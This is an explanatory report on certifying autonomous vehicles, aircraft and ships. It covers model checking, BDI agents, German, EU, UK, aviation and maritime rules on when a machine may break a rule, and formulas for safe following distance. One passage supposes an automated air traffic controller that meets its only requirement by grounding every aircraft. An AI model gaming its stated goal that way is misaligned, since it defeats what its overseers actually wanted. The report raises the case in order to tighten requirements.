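# Certifying autonomous systems that follow rules and make ethical choices

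## What certification means when a machine makes the decisions

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes and carries out its own decisions without a human supervising each one. Unmanned aircraft, driverless cars, crewless ships and some software agents fit this description to varying degrees. Many of them take over work that people do under rules, such as the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. Society also trusts those people to break a rule when following it would do serious harm. An independent body certifies a system by determining that it conforms to the regulations that apply to it. This process suits autonomous systems poorly because it must now also cover judgement, which regulators have so far assessed by examining people.

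### The aircraft and its pilot

Aviation regulators approve the aircraft and its pilot separately. The manufacturer of a new type of aircraft must show the regulator that the design meets an airworthiness code, and the prototype then receives a type certificate. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration also issues a production certificate for the manufacturing process and an airworthiness certificate for operation, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023). None of these certificates covers the pilot's judgement. Cameron, Webster and colleagues (2011) note in *Certification of a Civil UAS* (unmanned autonomous systems) that the manufacturer need not consider pilot certification, since everyone assumes that a suitably qualified crew will fly the aircraft.

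Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, divide aviation safety into "safe to fly" and "flown safely". Whether an aircraft is safe to fly depends largely on failure rates. Minor failures must occur less than once in a thousand flight hours, and catastrophic ones less than once in a billion. Whether it is flown safely depends on procedures and the pilot. Early in a design, engineers check whether the system might perform each of its functions without being commanded to, fail to perform it, or perform it wrongly, but this analysis does not cover the pilot's decisions.

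An operator on the ground only partly replaces a pilot on board. The operator cannot hear or feel the aircraft and depends on a data link. When the link drops, as Cameron and colleagues observe, the aircraft has to make the decisions that the pilot would have made. Nobody has certified the software's judgement in making them, because the aircraft's certificate has never covered judgement and the operator's licence covers only the operator.

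This gap has stayed hidden because safety arguments for aircraft usually assume that a pilot with the right information will act to keep the aircraft safe. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) notes that the analysis rarely goes any further. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) adds that no system requirement spells out the professional behaviour that people expect of a trained pilot, driver or operator. It gives the examples of a pilot who knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts and who would notice if a wing came off. Aircraft do not have a sensor for every such fault, and software will allow for one only if somebody has designed it to.

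One approach is to examine software the way we examine pilots. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) points out that society certifies tools and people differently. A tool's certificate confirms that it operates within stated limits when its owner maintains it properly. A certificate for a person in a responsible position rests on an examination of understanding and skill, which is sometimes repeated. An autonomous system seems to need both kinds of certification, but the examination would have to change, because a program could store every answer to a written test and still be unable to apply any of them. Fisher and colleagues therefore use the licence as a source of requirements. They would list the abilities it tests, find ways to test software for them, and add qualities that examiners don't test in humans, such as common sense and a wish to stay alive.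 They would drop some of the licence's items, such as aggressiveness and sensitivity to criticism. The result is a list of things to check, but not yet a procedure for approval. A University of Maryland dissertation, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, notes that no method existed for certifying a vehicle to make a qualified pilot's decisions, and proposes one.

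Cameron and colleagues expected regulators to apply existing codes to the parts of an unmanned aircraft that a piloted one would also have, and new rules, then unpublished, to the parts that replace the pilot. But designers wanted clear requirements before they built anything, while regulators wanted to examine an existing system before they wrote those requirements. Patchett and colleagues described the same impasse four years later.

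### Regulation, standard and certificate

Fisher and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. A *regulation* is a rule, policy or law that an acknowledged authority issues to ensure that people design and operate systems safely. *Certification* is an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations. A *standard* is a document, usually written by a panel of experts, that gives guidance on how to prove compliance. For example, a regulation in the European airworthiness code requires a manufacturer to justify that no probable failure will have unacceptable consequences. DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, describes how to produce software that a regulator will accept under such a code.

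Certification in this sense is a legal assessment, not a scientific one. A regulator may approve a system because of its tests and good record, even if nobody has proved anything about it. It may also reject a system that has a correct proof if it considers the proved requirement incomplete or irrelevant. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe the process as a negotiation in which the applicant presents evidence to convince an authority that it has explored the relevant safety requirements and dealt with them. Technical results are part of that evidence. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, likewise treats checking a system against a regulator's essential requirements as one part of certification.

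### Verification and validation

Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation shows that those requirements are the ones people wanted. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version, in which verification means asking "Am I building the product right?" and validation means asking "Am I building the right product?"

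A system can pass verification and still be useless. Suppose an automated air traffic controller's only requirement is to keep the airspace free of conflicts. Fisher and colleagues observe that it could do so by grounding every aircraft. They suggest asking regulators for figures on how busy the system has to be, such as the longest acceptable wait for take-off, so that a system that grounds every aircraft would fail verification.

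Testing samples a system's behaviour and guarantees nothing outside the sample. Formal verification starts from a requirement written in logic and uses mathematical proof or exhaustive search to establish whether the system meets it in every case. Its most popular form is *model checking*, in which a tool explores every possible execution of a model of the system. The tool either reports that the requirement holds throughout or returns a *counterexample*, a step-by-step path from the starting state to a violation.

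Requirements on behaviour usually involve time, so engineers write them in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. For example, the formula □¬bad means that nothing bad ever happens.

### A controller at a red light

A very small example shows the whole procedure. Consider a vehicle controller with four states, in which each step of the model moves to the next state:

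| State | Light | Vehicle | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | green | moving | Slow |
| Slow | amber | moving | Wait |
| Wait | red | stopped | Drive |
| Cross | red | moving | Drive |

The requirement is "always, if the light is red, the vehicle is stopped", or □(red → stopped). The checker begins in Drive, where the light is green, so the requirement does not apply. Nor does it apply in Slow, where the light is amber. In Wait the light is red and the vehicle is stopped, so the requirement is met. Wait leads back to Drive, which the checker has already examined, so the search ends and the requirement holds. Cross would violate it, but no transition from the other three states leads there.

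Now a programmer adds a transition from Slow to Cross, for when the vehicle is too near the line to brake comfortably. The checker follows both transitions out of Slow and returns the path Drive, Slow, Cross, in which the vehicle keeps moving after the light turns red. Road tests could easily have missed this. If this situation occurs once in ten thousand approaches, a thousand test runs will most likely all end in Wait.

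After seeing the counterexample, the engineer may delete the new transition, or she may decide that a vehicle already over the line when the light changes ought to clear the junction. In that case the requirement needs an exception and the controller may be right. Verification has then led to a question of validation, which is whether the requirement itself is correct. A controller can also meet the requirement and still be wrong. If the programmer makes Wait lead back to itself, the vehicle stands at the line for good, and the red-light requirement still holds. A second requirement, □◇moving ("always, the vehicle will eventually move"), rules that design out.

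The checker's results apply only to the model. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), discussing an early attempt to verify an unmanned aircraft against the Rules of the Air, says that such a result depends on the formula keeping the intended meaning of the sentence it replaces and on the model faithfully representing the actual aircraft. The toy controller satisfies its requirement partly because the table makes the vehicle stop by the time amber turns to red. A real vehicle might not stop in time on ice, which the model doesn't include. Engineers can also quite easily produce models too large for present tools to analyse.

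### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

A checker can easily explore four states, but it can't go through every possible value of an aircraft's position, speed and attitude, because these vary continuously. Fisher, Dennis and Webster get round this with a layered design that many autonomous systems already share. The bottom layer is the hardware (engines, sensors, control surfaces). The middle layer is continuous control, the work of an ordinary autopilot. In the simulated aircraft that Cameron and colleagues built, for example, one controller compares the current heading with the heading to the next waypoint and banks the aircraft to reduce the difference, with a limiter that aims to hold the turn to three degrees a second. The top layer is a separate program, the *agent*, which decides where to go. It leaves the flying to the autopilot and acts again when a fault occurs, the destination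 changes or something unexpected happens.

Engineers then check each layer with a method that suits it, using control mathematics for the middle layer, physical tests for the hardware and formal verification for the agent. The agent rarely needs an exact sensor value, because the control layer alerts it when a quantity crosses a threshold. Its decisions therefore depend on a limited set of discrete facts, such as whether a threshold has been crossed, much as the toy controller's do. Engineers can also combine decisions and continuous control in one model, a hybrid automaton. However, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) reports that such models cope badly as the decisions grow more complex, and that it is hard to extract from them an account of why the system did what it did.

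The agents in this line of work are mostly *BDI agents*, after beliefs, desires and intentions. These psychological terms refer to data structures. A belief is information the program holds about itself or its surroundings, and it may be wrong. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the program is currently pursuing. The programmer also supplies plans. Each plan has a trigger (the event that calls for it), a guard (the beliefs that must be present before the agent may use it) and a body (the steps to carry out). In an example from Fisher, Dennis and Webster, the trigger is the goal of eating. The guard requires the belief that the agent has money and the absence of any belief that it has food. The body is to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and add the belief that the agent has eaten. A BDI program repeatedly turns sensor readings into beliefs, processes messages,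 selects an intention and a plan, and executes the next steps.

We judge ordinary software by what it does and when, but if a program makes its own decisions, we also want to know why, because the reason can change the verdict. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it holds a false belief about the limit with a car that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid an accident. The two look identical from the roadside. A BDI agent's reasons are written in its program, so an investigator can see which beliefs and which plan led it to speed, and a model checker can search for every situation in which they would do so again.

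Programs that learn their behaviour from data, such as neural networks, offer no comparable list of reasons. They do better at tasks that nobody knows how to reduce to rules, such as recognising a pedestrian, and they avoid the work of writing rules by hand. Luckcuck recommends using explicit rules for high-level decisions and learned components only where rules are unsuitable. A regulator who relies on inspecting the agent depends on the developer having built the system that way.

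Verifying the agent alone also limits the result to the agent's decisions, leaving out their effects. Dennis and colleagues replace □¬bad (nothing bad is ever the case) with □B¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is the case), where B stands for "the agent believes". To check this, they feed the agent every possible combination of perceptions without modelling how the world produces them, so an agent that passes may still fly into a hillside that its sensors failed to detect.

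Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend the narrower guarantee on two grounds. First, nobody can model the real world exactly, so a guarantee about effects would depend on assumptions hidden in the model. Second, people judge each other in much the same way, accepting that someone acted safely if they considered the available information and competently chose the safest course. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because licensing authorities test a driver's eyesight as well as her judgement. The researchers accept that a complete analysis also has to establish how accurate and reliable the agent's beliefs are, which requires other methods.

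### Three questions

An independent body might be able to certify that an autonomous system follows rules. The rules are already written down, and model checking could supply part of the evidence if someone can translate prose meant for human readers into logic without losing its meaning.

Charisi and colleagues think it is possible in principle to formally verify that a system makes ethical choices if it acts on mathematically specified rules. They are much less sure where the ethical requirements should come from, since regulators, designers and users all have some claim to set them.

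A system that both follows rules and makes ethical choices is hard to certify because the two can conflict. Fisher and colleagues, who assign rules and principles to separate layers of their framework, describe an unmanned aircraft that is about to crash beside an unpopulated area closed off by an electronic boundary. If the aircraft stays outside the boundary, it will come down among people. A human operator should tell air traffic control that the aircraft is going to cross, and then cross. In this case, a proof that the agent never crosses a boundary would prove that it does the wrong thing. If the agent is allowed to cross for a good enough reason, the guarantee that it keeps the rule is only as precise as the definition of a good enough reason.

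## What the law requires of autonomous vehicles, aircraft and ships

The law differs on when cars, aircraft and ships may break a rule. In Germany, a driverless car that can go on only by breaking a rule must stop and ask a person. Britain accepts a small risk that a driverless car will commit an offence. Aviation law lets a pilot break almost any rule in an emergency, and the collision regulations at sea treat departing from the rules as part of good seamanship when danger is immediate. A certifying body must therefore check different things under each regime.

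### Germany: stop and ask

In 2021 the German parliament added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. These sections allow driverless vehicles to operate regularly on public roads, in areas that an authority has approved. The lawmakers gave shuttle buses and goods vehicles as examples, according to an English summary by the Library of Congress (2021). The official text, amended up to May 2026, is Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909).

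Section 1e(2) requires the vehicle's equipment to be able to handle all the driving in the approved area without a driver's intervention or constant supervision. The equipment must also be able to comply, by itself, with the traffic rules addressed to whoever drives the vehicle. The section does not set a tolerated number of violations.

Two limits make this strict duty easier to meet. First, the duty covers only rules about driving. The government's explanatory memorandum, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), lists other rules that a driver normally looks after, such as those on tyres, loads and seat belts. The vehicle's owner must arrange for people to keep these, because the government saw no sign that a vehicle could monitor them. Second, the duty applies only inside the approved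 area, so a developer can meet it by shrinking that area. If a vehicle can't follow certain rules because they are too complex or depend on communication with other road users, the authority leaves out the places where those rules matter. The memorandum's examples are level crossings without barriers and places where farm or forest tracks join the road.

Even in a well-chosen area, a vehicle will sometimes be unable to continue without breaking a rule. It must then enter a *minimal-risk condition*, which means stopping in the safest place possible and switching on its hazard lights. It need not make an emergency stop. Under the memorandum, it should use the next available stopping place, and how urgently it should stop depends on how serious the fault is.

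A person called the *technical supervisor* can then get the vehicle moving again. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The vehicle proposes one or more manoeuvres that would let it continue, and sends data about the situation.
2. The supervisor assesses the proposal. If the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety, the supervisor must release it.
3. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

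The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no remote driving" among the principles behind the law, so the supervisor never steers the vehicle. The supervisor may approve a departure from a rule and, if the vehicle can't cope with a situation, may also specify a manoeuvre for it to perform. The vehicle must check any such instruction. If following it would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse and enter the minimal-risk condition instead.

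The memorandum gives everyday examples, such as a traffic light stuck on red or a crashed car that can only be passed on the wrong side of the road. Human drivers solve such problems by watching each other and taking turns. The government doubted that early autonomous vehicles could do this, so it gave the decision to a human supervisor. It described the supervisor's task as approving manoeuvres that would violate a rule in the abstract but are permissible in the concrete situation. On this description, the supervisor judges whether the law already permits the manoeuvre rather than granting an exemption.

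Parliament strengthened the role of the supervisor's judgement. The government's draft required the supervisor to release a manoeuvre once the vehicle had displayed it and the data made an assessment possible. The enacted version also explicitly requires the supervisor to evaluate the manoeuvre, which must not endanger road safety. The draft's supervisor would have been hard to defend as a safeguard, because an operator who approves whatever the vehicle suggests adds little to the vehicle's own decision.

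The procedure is too slow for emergencies that unfold in a second. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car can miss her only by crossing a solid white line. The car has no time to stop and send a proposal, and according to the memorandum it must deal with such brief disturbances by itself. The Act requires the vehicle to comply with traffic rules and, in the same numbered clause, to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. It doesn't state which duty takes priority when the only way to avoid an accident is to break a rule. Almost anyone would want the car to cross the line, and the priority the Act gives to human life supports that choice. To prove that the car obeys the Act, a developer still has to choose an interpretation, and the approving authority has to accept it.

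### When every option causes harm

The German Act goes further than most traffic law in regulating what a vehicle does when it can't avoid harm altogether. The accident-avoidance system must satisfy three conditions:

- its design must aim at avoiding and reducing damage;
- if harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it must take account of their importance, with human life as the highest priority;
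- if danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it must not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

The government's memorandum lists age, sex and physical or mental condition as examples of personal characteristics. The government based the prohibition on the constitution's guarantee of human dignity and on the right to life and physical integrity. It also drew on the work of an ethics commission that the transport ministry had set up to consider automated driving. It chose general principles over a list of dilemmas with prescribed answers because any such list would be incomplete.

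These conditions settle some cases completely. If a car with failing brakes can hit either a parked van or a pedestrian, it must hit the van, however expensive the van is, as long as this puts nobody else's life at risk. If it can hit either a child or an elderly man, it cannot choose between them by age, but the Act sets no other criterion for the choice. A designer could have the car brake in a straight line or take the path with the lowest impact speed, and both policies would avoid weighting people by personal characteristics.

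The number of people at risk isn't a personal characteristic, so the wording of the Act doesn't obviously stop a car from endangering one person instead of five. The ethics commission said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable, but also that people who create mobility risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. Parliament put neither statement into the Act.

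Age may also matter for estimating danger. Children move less predictably than adults, so a car that identifies a child at the kerb has good reason to slow down earlier. The prohibition concerns using personal characteristics to weigh lives once danger to one person or another is unavoidable. This distinction is less clear inside a trained neural network, where a single internal quantity may affect both the prediction of movement and the choice of path. A partial check is to change only the age or sex of a simulated person, hold the predicted movements fixed, and see whether the car's choice changes.

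The European Union has adopted much of this approach. Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the type approval of automated driving systems for fully automated vehicles, also requires compliance with traffic rules and forbids weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. Unlike section 1e, it also forbids subordinating the protection of people outside the vehicle to that of its occupants. This counters a commercial incentive to favor occupants, since manufacturers sell cars to the people who will ride in them. The German Act now accepts EU type approval under this regulation in place of the German operating permit, so a vehicle can reach German roads by meeting either set of technical requirements. Traffic rules and the exceptions to them remain national.

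### Speeding to save a life

In a footnote to their discussion of why a car might speed, Fisher and colleagues write that a driver in Germany may not exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation, on the grounds that nobody should endanger one person's life to save another's. If this were right, a car that never speeds would never miss a justified exception, and certifying it would be much simpler.

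The claim is too strong as a general statement about drivers. Speeding is ordinarily a regulatory offence, and section 16 of Germany's Act on Regulatory Offences contains a defence of necessity. A person who commits an otherwise forbidden act does not act unlawfully if all of the following are true:

- there is a present danger to life, limb, liberty, property or another legal interest;
- there is no other way to avert it;
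- the person acts in order to avert it, from themselves or from someone else;
- the interest protected substantially outweighs the interest harmed, taking into account how great the danger to each is;
- the act is an appropriate means of averting the danger.

Nothing in this list excludes speeding. The argument about endangering other people, which Fisher and colleagues report, is part of the weighing of interests but does not settle it in advance. If a driver's passenger is bleeding heavily, the road is empty, and the hospital is five minutes away while an ambulance would take thirty, modestly exceeding the limit adds little danger for anyone else and may save a life. The defence fails if the route passes a school at closing time or an ambulance is around the corner. Most drivers who plead an emergency will not meet these conditions, since calling an ambulance is usually another way to avert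 the danger, but the defence remains open to the few who do.

Section 35 of Germany's Road Traffic Regulations exempts ambulances from the traffic rules when the greatest haste is needed to save a life or prevent serious damage to health. The legislature has therefore accepted that saving one person can justify some added risk to others, at least when a trained crew creates that risk.

For a driverless car under section 1e, however, Fisher and colleagues come close to the right result. Suppose the bleeding passenger is in an autonomous shuttle. The technical supervisor can give approval if the shuttle could continue only by breaking a rule, or if something prevents its equipment from handling the driving. Neither condition is met, because the shuttle can continue within the speed limit and its equipment can handle the driving, so it has to keep to the limit. The passenger can stop the vehicle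 by deactivating the autonomous driving function, and the supervisor must then contact the people on board and could call an ambulance. That may well be the best policy, but it allows less discretion than section 16 leaves to a human driver.

The necessity defence is also hard to apply to software. It protects a person who acts in response to a present danger, but an engineer who programs a car to speed under certain conditions does so months or years before the danger exists. Lawyers can argue about whether to assess the danger when the engineer writes the rule or when the car applies it. The more practical difficulty for a certifying body is that "substantially outweighs" calls for a judgement about a particular case, while the program needs a threshold before the case arises.

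### Britain: an acceptably low risk

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines compliance differently. Before a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving, it must be capable of travelling autonomously both "safely" and "legally". Under section 1, a vehicle travels safely if it travels to an acceptably safe standard, and legally if it travels "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". A traffic infraction is, broadly, something that would be an offence or incur a penalty if a person had been driving.

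A British vehicle can thus satisfy the legal test even though everyone expects it to break a traffic rule occasionally. The test is realistic, because sensors misread signs, road markings wear away, and no human driver has a perfect record either. It also changes the evidence that a developer needs. A single counterexample from a model checker would refute the claim that a vehicle never crosses a red light, but not the claim that the risk is acceptably low, which depends on how often the circumstances in the counterexample arise. The developer has to estimate that frequency from tests, simulations and road records, and a proof about the agent's decisions can supply only part of the estimate.

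The definition counts infractions regardless of the reasons for them. Suppose two cars each cross a solid line once in ten thousand kilometres. One crosses because it sometimes mistakes the line for a shadow. The other crosses only to pass a fallen cyclist, after checking that the opposite lane is clear. Their infraction rates are identical, but most people would want the second car on the road and the first one repaired. The Act's safety requirement could still distinguish them. But if a developer lowers the second car's rate by making it wait behind the cyclist indefinitely, the car becomes more "legal" under the definition even though its driving hasn't improved.

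Parliament left the meaning of "acceptably" largely to the government. The Secretary of State must prepare a *Statement of Safety Principles* for use in assessing vehicles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety overall. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In June 2025, the Department for Transport opened a call for evidence on the principles and was planning to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The Act itself contains nothing like Germany's rule against weighting lives.

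### The pilot's emergency authority

Aviation law gives the clearest permission to break rules. Under the US regulation 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. In an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in Part 91 "to the extent required to meet that emergency" (paragraph (b)), but must send the Federal Aviation Administration a written report of the deviation if it asks for one. The international Rules of the Air also allow departures that are absolutely necessary in the interests of safety.

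This permission covers a very broad range of rules, but it applies only in an emergency that requires immediate action, and the pilot may deviate only as far as the emergency demands. A pilot with a failing engine may cross closed airspace to reach a runway, but may not cross more of that airspace to shorten the route. The regulation does not list emergencies or rank rules by importance. Regulators could leave those judgments to the pilot because they had examined and licensed her.

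For an unmanned aircraft, the simplest solution is to give the same authority to a pilot on the ground. American rules for small drones do this in 14 CFR 107.21, which allows the remote pilot in command to deviate from the rules in an emergency. This works as long as the pilot knows about the emergency and can still command the aircraft. If the data link has failed, the pilot cannot use that authority. Fisher and colleagues describe a crashing aircraft confined by an electronic boundary. A remote pilot could lawfully order it across, but an aircraft without a link would need to have that decision built in. Section 107.21 gives the authority to a person and does not mention a program acting in that person's place.

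### Ships and special circumstances

Rule 2 of the COLREGS, the rules for preventing collisions at sea, requires mariners to interpret and follow the rules with due regard to all dangers of navigation and to special circumstances that may make a departure "necessary to avoid immediate danger". Under the same rule, compliance does not excuse a vessel, its owner, its master or its crew from neglecting any precaution that ordinary seamanship or the circumstances require. A pilot is allowed to deviate in an emergency, but a mariner who keeps rigidly to the rules and collides with another ship may have broken Rule 2.

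The COLREGS define duties between pairs of vessels, so a vessel's duties can conflict when several ships meet. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, describe a vessel that one ship is overtaking while another crosses its path. The vessel must hold its course and speed for the overtaking ship and turn to starboard for the crossing one, but it cannot do both. Rule 2 puts avoiding collisions above strict compliance, but it does not specify which duty the vessel should break.

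Lercher and colleagues respond by treating the law as a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some items unranked against each other. For example, avoiding a collision outranks the encounter rules, while two of those rules may have no order between them. One course of action is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some concern, it does better on a more important one. Regulators can add rankings later, and the researchers prove that this never adds to the outcomes the vessels could settle on, though it may remove some. They tested the method on seven encounters of up to four vessels. For every rule that the chosen plans broke, they could certify either that a duty ranked above it or unranked against it forced the violation, or that no available manoeuvre would have satisfied the rule. This is useful evidence of why a ship broke a rule, but it justifies the violation only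 if the ranking is right, and the COLREGS supply only part of that ranking.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in 2026. According to Lercher and colleagues, the code requires autonomous vessels to comply with the COLREGS. The IMO had planned this first version as a voluntary code, with a mandatory one to follow, so for now its legal force may depend on which countries choose to apply it. The COLREGS already bind ships, however, and an uncrewed vessel that must comply with them must comply with Rule 2, so its software has to recognise special circumstances, which the rule deliberately does not define.

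### Who may depart when nobody is aboard

German lawmakers required a human supervisor partly because of older treaties. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic was written on the assumption that somebody controls each vehicle. The government relied on a 2018 resolution of a United Nations road-safety forum, which treats a driverless vehicle as compatible with the convention if a person inside or outside the vehicle can deactivate it. The Deutscher Bundestag memorandum adds that the supervisor must be a natural person, so that a company's internal organisation can't interfere with the supervisor's duties. One supervisor may look after several vehicles without watching them continuously, but must be ready to respond to a request from any of them.

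Similarly, the IMO's working groups agreed while drafting the code for ships that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who need not be on board but should be able to intervene when necessary. Britain's Act has no comparable role with the power to approve violations. It relies instead on the risk of infractions being low enough.

It makes sense to give this power to a remote human only if there is time to consult her. A shuttle stuck at a broken traffic light can wait for an answer, and German law requires it to enter the minimal-risk condition if it loses its radio connection. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a large ship may need a long distance to stop and may then drift into danger. These vehicles may have to choose between breaking a rule and causing harm while their supervisor is out of reach. The law still grants its permissions mainly to people, so the vehicles'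 designers have to write the exceptions in advance and persuade the regulator to accept them.

The regimes compare as follows.

| Regime | Standard of compliance | Who may depart from a rule | Ethical priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Road Traffic Act, section 1e | Strict, within the approved area | Technical supervisor, by releasing a manoeuvre | Human life first; no weighting by personal characteristics |
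| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Strict, under national traffic rules | Depends on national law | No weighting by personal characteristics; people outside not ranked below occupants |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Tolerates an acceptably low risk of infractions | No separate power in the Act | None stated in the Act |
| US aviation, 14 CFR 91.3 and 107.21 | Strict, except in an emergency | Pilot or remote pilot in command | None stated in these sections |
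| COLREGS, Rule 2 | Strict, except where departure is necessary to avoid immediate danger | Those responsible for the vessel | Avoiding collisions before strict compliance |

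## Turning a regulation into a formula that can be checked

Before designers can write a rule and its exceptions into software, they must settle exactly what the rule requires, which traffic law seldom specifies. It uses words such as "safe" and "endanger", which drivers interpret as they drive. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) attributes this to the limits of human drivers, who can see which lane a car is in but can't accurately compare speeds, so the rules mostly refer to positions. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, add that courts must be able to decide cases even when they have little evidence. An autonomous vehicle measures and records the traffic around it, so it could follow more precise rules once someone has written them.

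### From sentence to formula

Section 4(1) of Germany's Road Traffic Regulations governs following distance. A driver must generally stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. Turning this sentence into a formula takes six steps:

1. Choose the rule and gather the statutes, judgments and commentaries that interpret it.
2. Separate the conditions under which the rule applies from the duty it imposes.
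3. Define each vague term by quantities that a vehicle can measure.
4. Add the exceptions.
5. Write the formula.
6. Test it on recorded or invented cases.

Maierhofer and colleagues follow most of these steps, but also restate the rule in precise everyday language before writing any logic, so a lawyer who can't read the formula can compare the restatement with the law. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, call the logical structure of a rule its *codification* and the definitions of its terms its *concretisation*. They consider concretisation the harder part. It is also easy to postpone; for example, *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) defines where a car needs a safe gap at a junction but does not specify the size of the gap.

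The codified distance rule is short: always, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, keep a safe distance from it. The conditions are easy to define, though "safe" is harder. The other vehicle is ahead if its rear is further along the road than the follower's front. The two share a lane if both touch any one lane, so a car straddling a line counts as being in two lanes.

### How far is far enough

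A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* travels v²/(2a) before it stops. The follower also covers some distance during its reaction time *t*, before it starts to brake. To stop behind the leader, it needs a starting gap larger than

d = v_f²/(2a_f) − v_l²/(2a_l) + v_f·t

where f stands for the follower and l for the leader. Suppose the follower is travelling at 30 m/s and the leader at 25 m/s, both can brake at 8 m/s², and the follower reacts in half a second. The follower needs 56.3 m to brake and the leader 39.1 m, a difference of 17.2 m. The follower covers another 15 m before it reacts, so the safe distance is about 32 m.

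The Regulations don't specify a braking rate or a reaction time, and the answer depends heavily on both. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of research on automated driving, mentions a German rule of thumb that avoids the calculation by setting the following distance in metres at half the speedometer reading. The table applies different assumptions to the same two cars.

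| Assumptions | Required distance |
|---|---|
| Both brake at 8 m/s², reaction time 0.5 s | 32 m |
| Both brake at 8 m/s², reaction time 1 s | 47 m |
| Both brake at 4 m/s² on a slippery road, reaction time 0.5 s | 49 m |
| Values used by Maierhofer and colleagues: follower 10 m/s², leader 10.5 m/s², reaction time 0.3 s | 24 m |
| Half the speedometer reading (108 km/h) | 54 m |

A developer who can choose the assumptions can therefore halve the legal minimum without changing a word of the rule.

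The formula also has a mathematical limit, because it compares only where the two vehicles stop, and they can collide before then. Suppose the leader brakes at only 5 m/s² and everything else stays the same. The formula now gives a minimum gap of 8.75 m, so a gap of 10 m looks safe. During the follower's reaction time the gap shrinks to 6.9 m, and the follower is then 7.5 m/s faster than the leader. Although the follower brakes harder, it can't lose the extra speed in time and hits the leader about 1.2 seconds later. The formula misses this collision because the follower's calculated stopping point is still behind the leader's.

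Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, worked out when this happens for a follower that reacts instantly, and Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues added the reaction time. The stopping-distance formula can fail only if the leader is still moving when the follower starts to brake and, at that moment, the follower:

- is faster than the leader;
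- can brake harder;
- will stop sooner.

If all of this is true, the follower needs a larger gap:

d = (v_f − v_l′)²/(2(a_f − a_l)) + v_f·t − (v_l·t − a_l·t²/2)

Here v_l′ is the leader's speed at the end of the reaction time. The first term is how much the gap shrinks while the follower brakes to match the leader's speed, and the rest is how much the gap shrinks before the follower brakes. In the example, these are 9.4 m and 3.1 m, so the safe distance is 12.5 m instead of 8.75 m. The original example, in which both cars brake equally hard, doesn't meet these conditions, so its answer of 32 m is correct. Maierhofer and colleagues keep the simpler formula valid by assuming that the leader can always brake harder than the follower.

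Both teams led by Rizaldi used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved that their checkers accept a distance exactly when no collision occurs in the braking model. The proofs cannot establish that a loaded lorry on a wet road will brake at the rate used in the model.

### When another car cuts in

A careful driver can lose a safe distance through no fault of her own if another car moves into the gap. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore give the follower three seconds to restore it. In slightly simplified notation, their rule is:

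□( same_lane(f, l) ∧ ahead(l, f) ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in(l, f) ∧ P ¬cut_in(l, f) ) → safe_distance(f, l) )

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". O[0, 3 s] means "at some moment in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". The inner bracket is true only at the moment a cut-in begins, when the leader is cutting in but was not doing so just before. The formula requires the follower to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane unless that vehicle began to cut in within the last three seconds.

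Small details of the formula have legal consequences. Without the part beginning with P, a car that lingered across the lane marking would keep restarting the follower's three seconds. The exception applies only when the leader cuts in, so it does not cover a follower that changes lanes and ends up too close behind another car. The researchers chose the three-second period themselves. It is workable because slowing down reduces the distance the follower needs. At 25 m/s, the same speed as the leader, the follower in the first example needs only 12.5 m.

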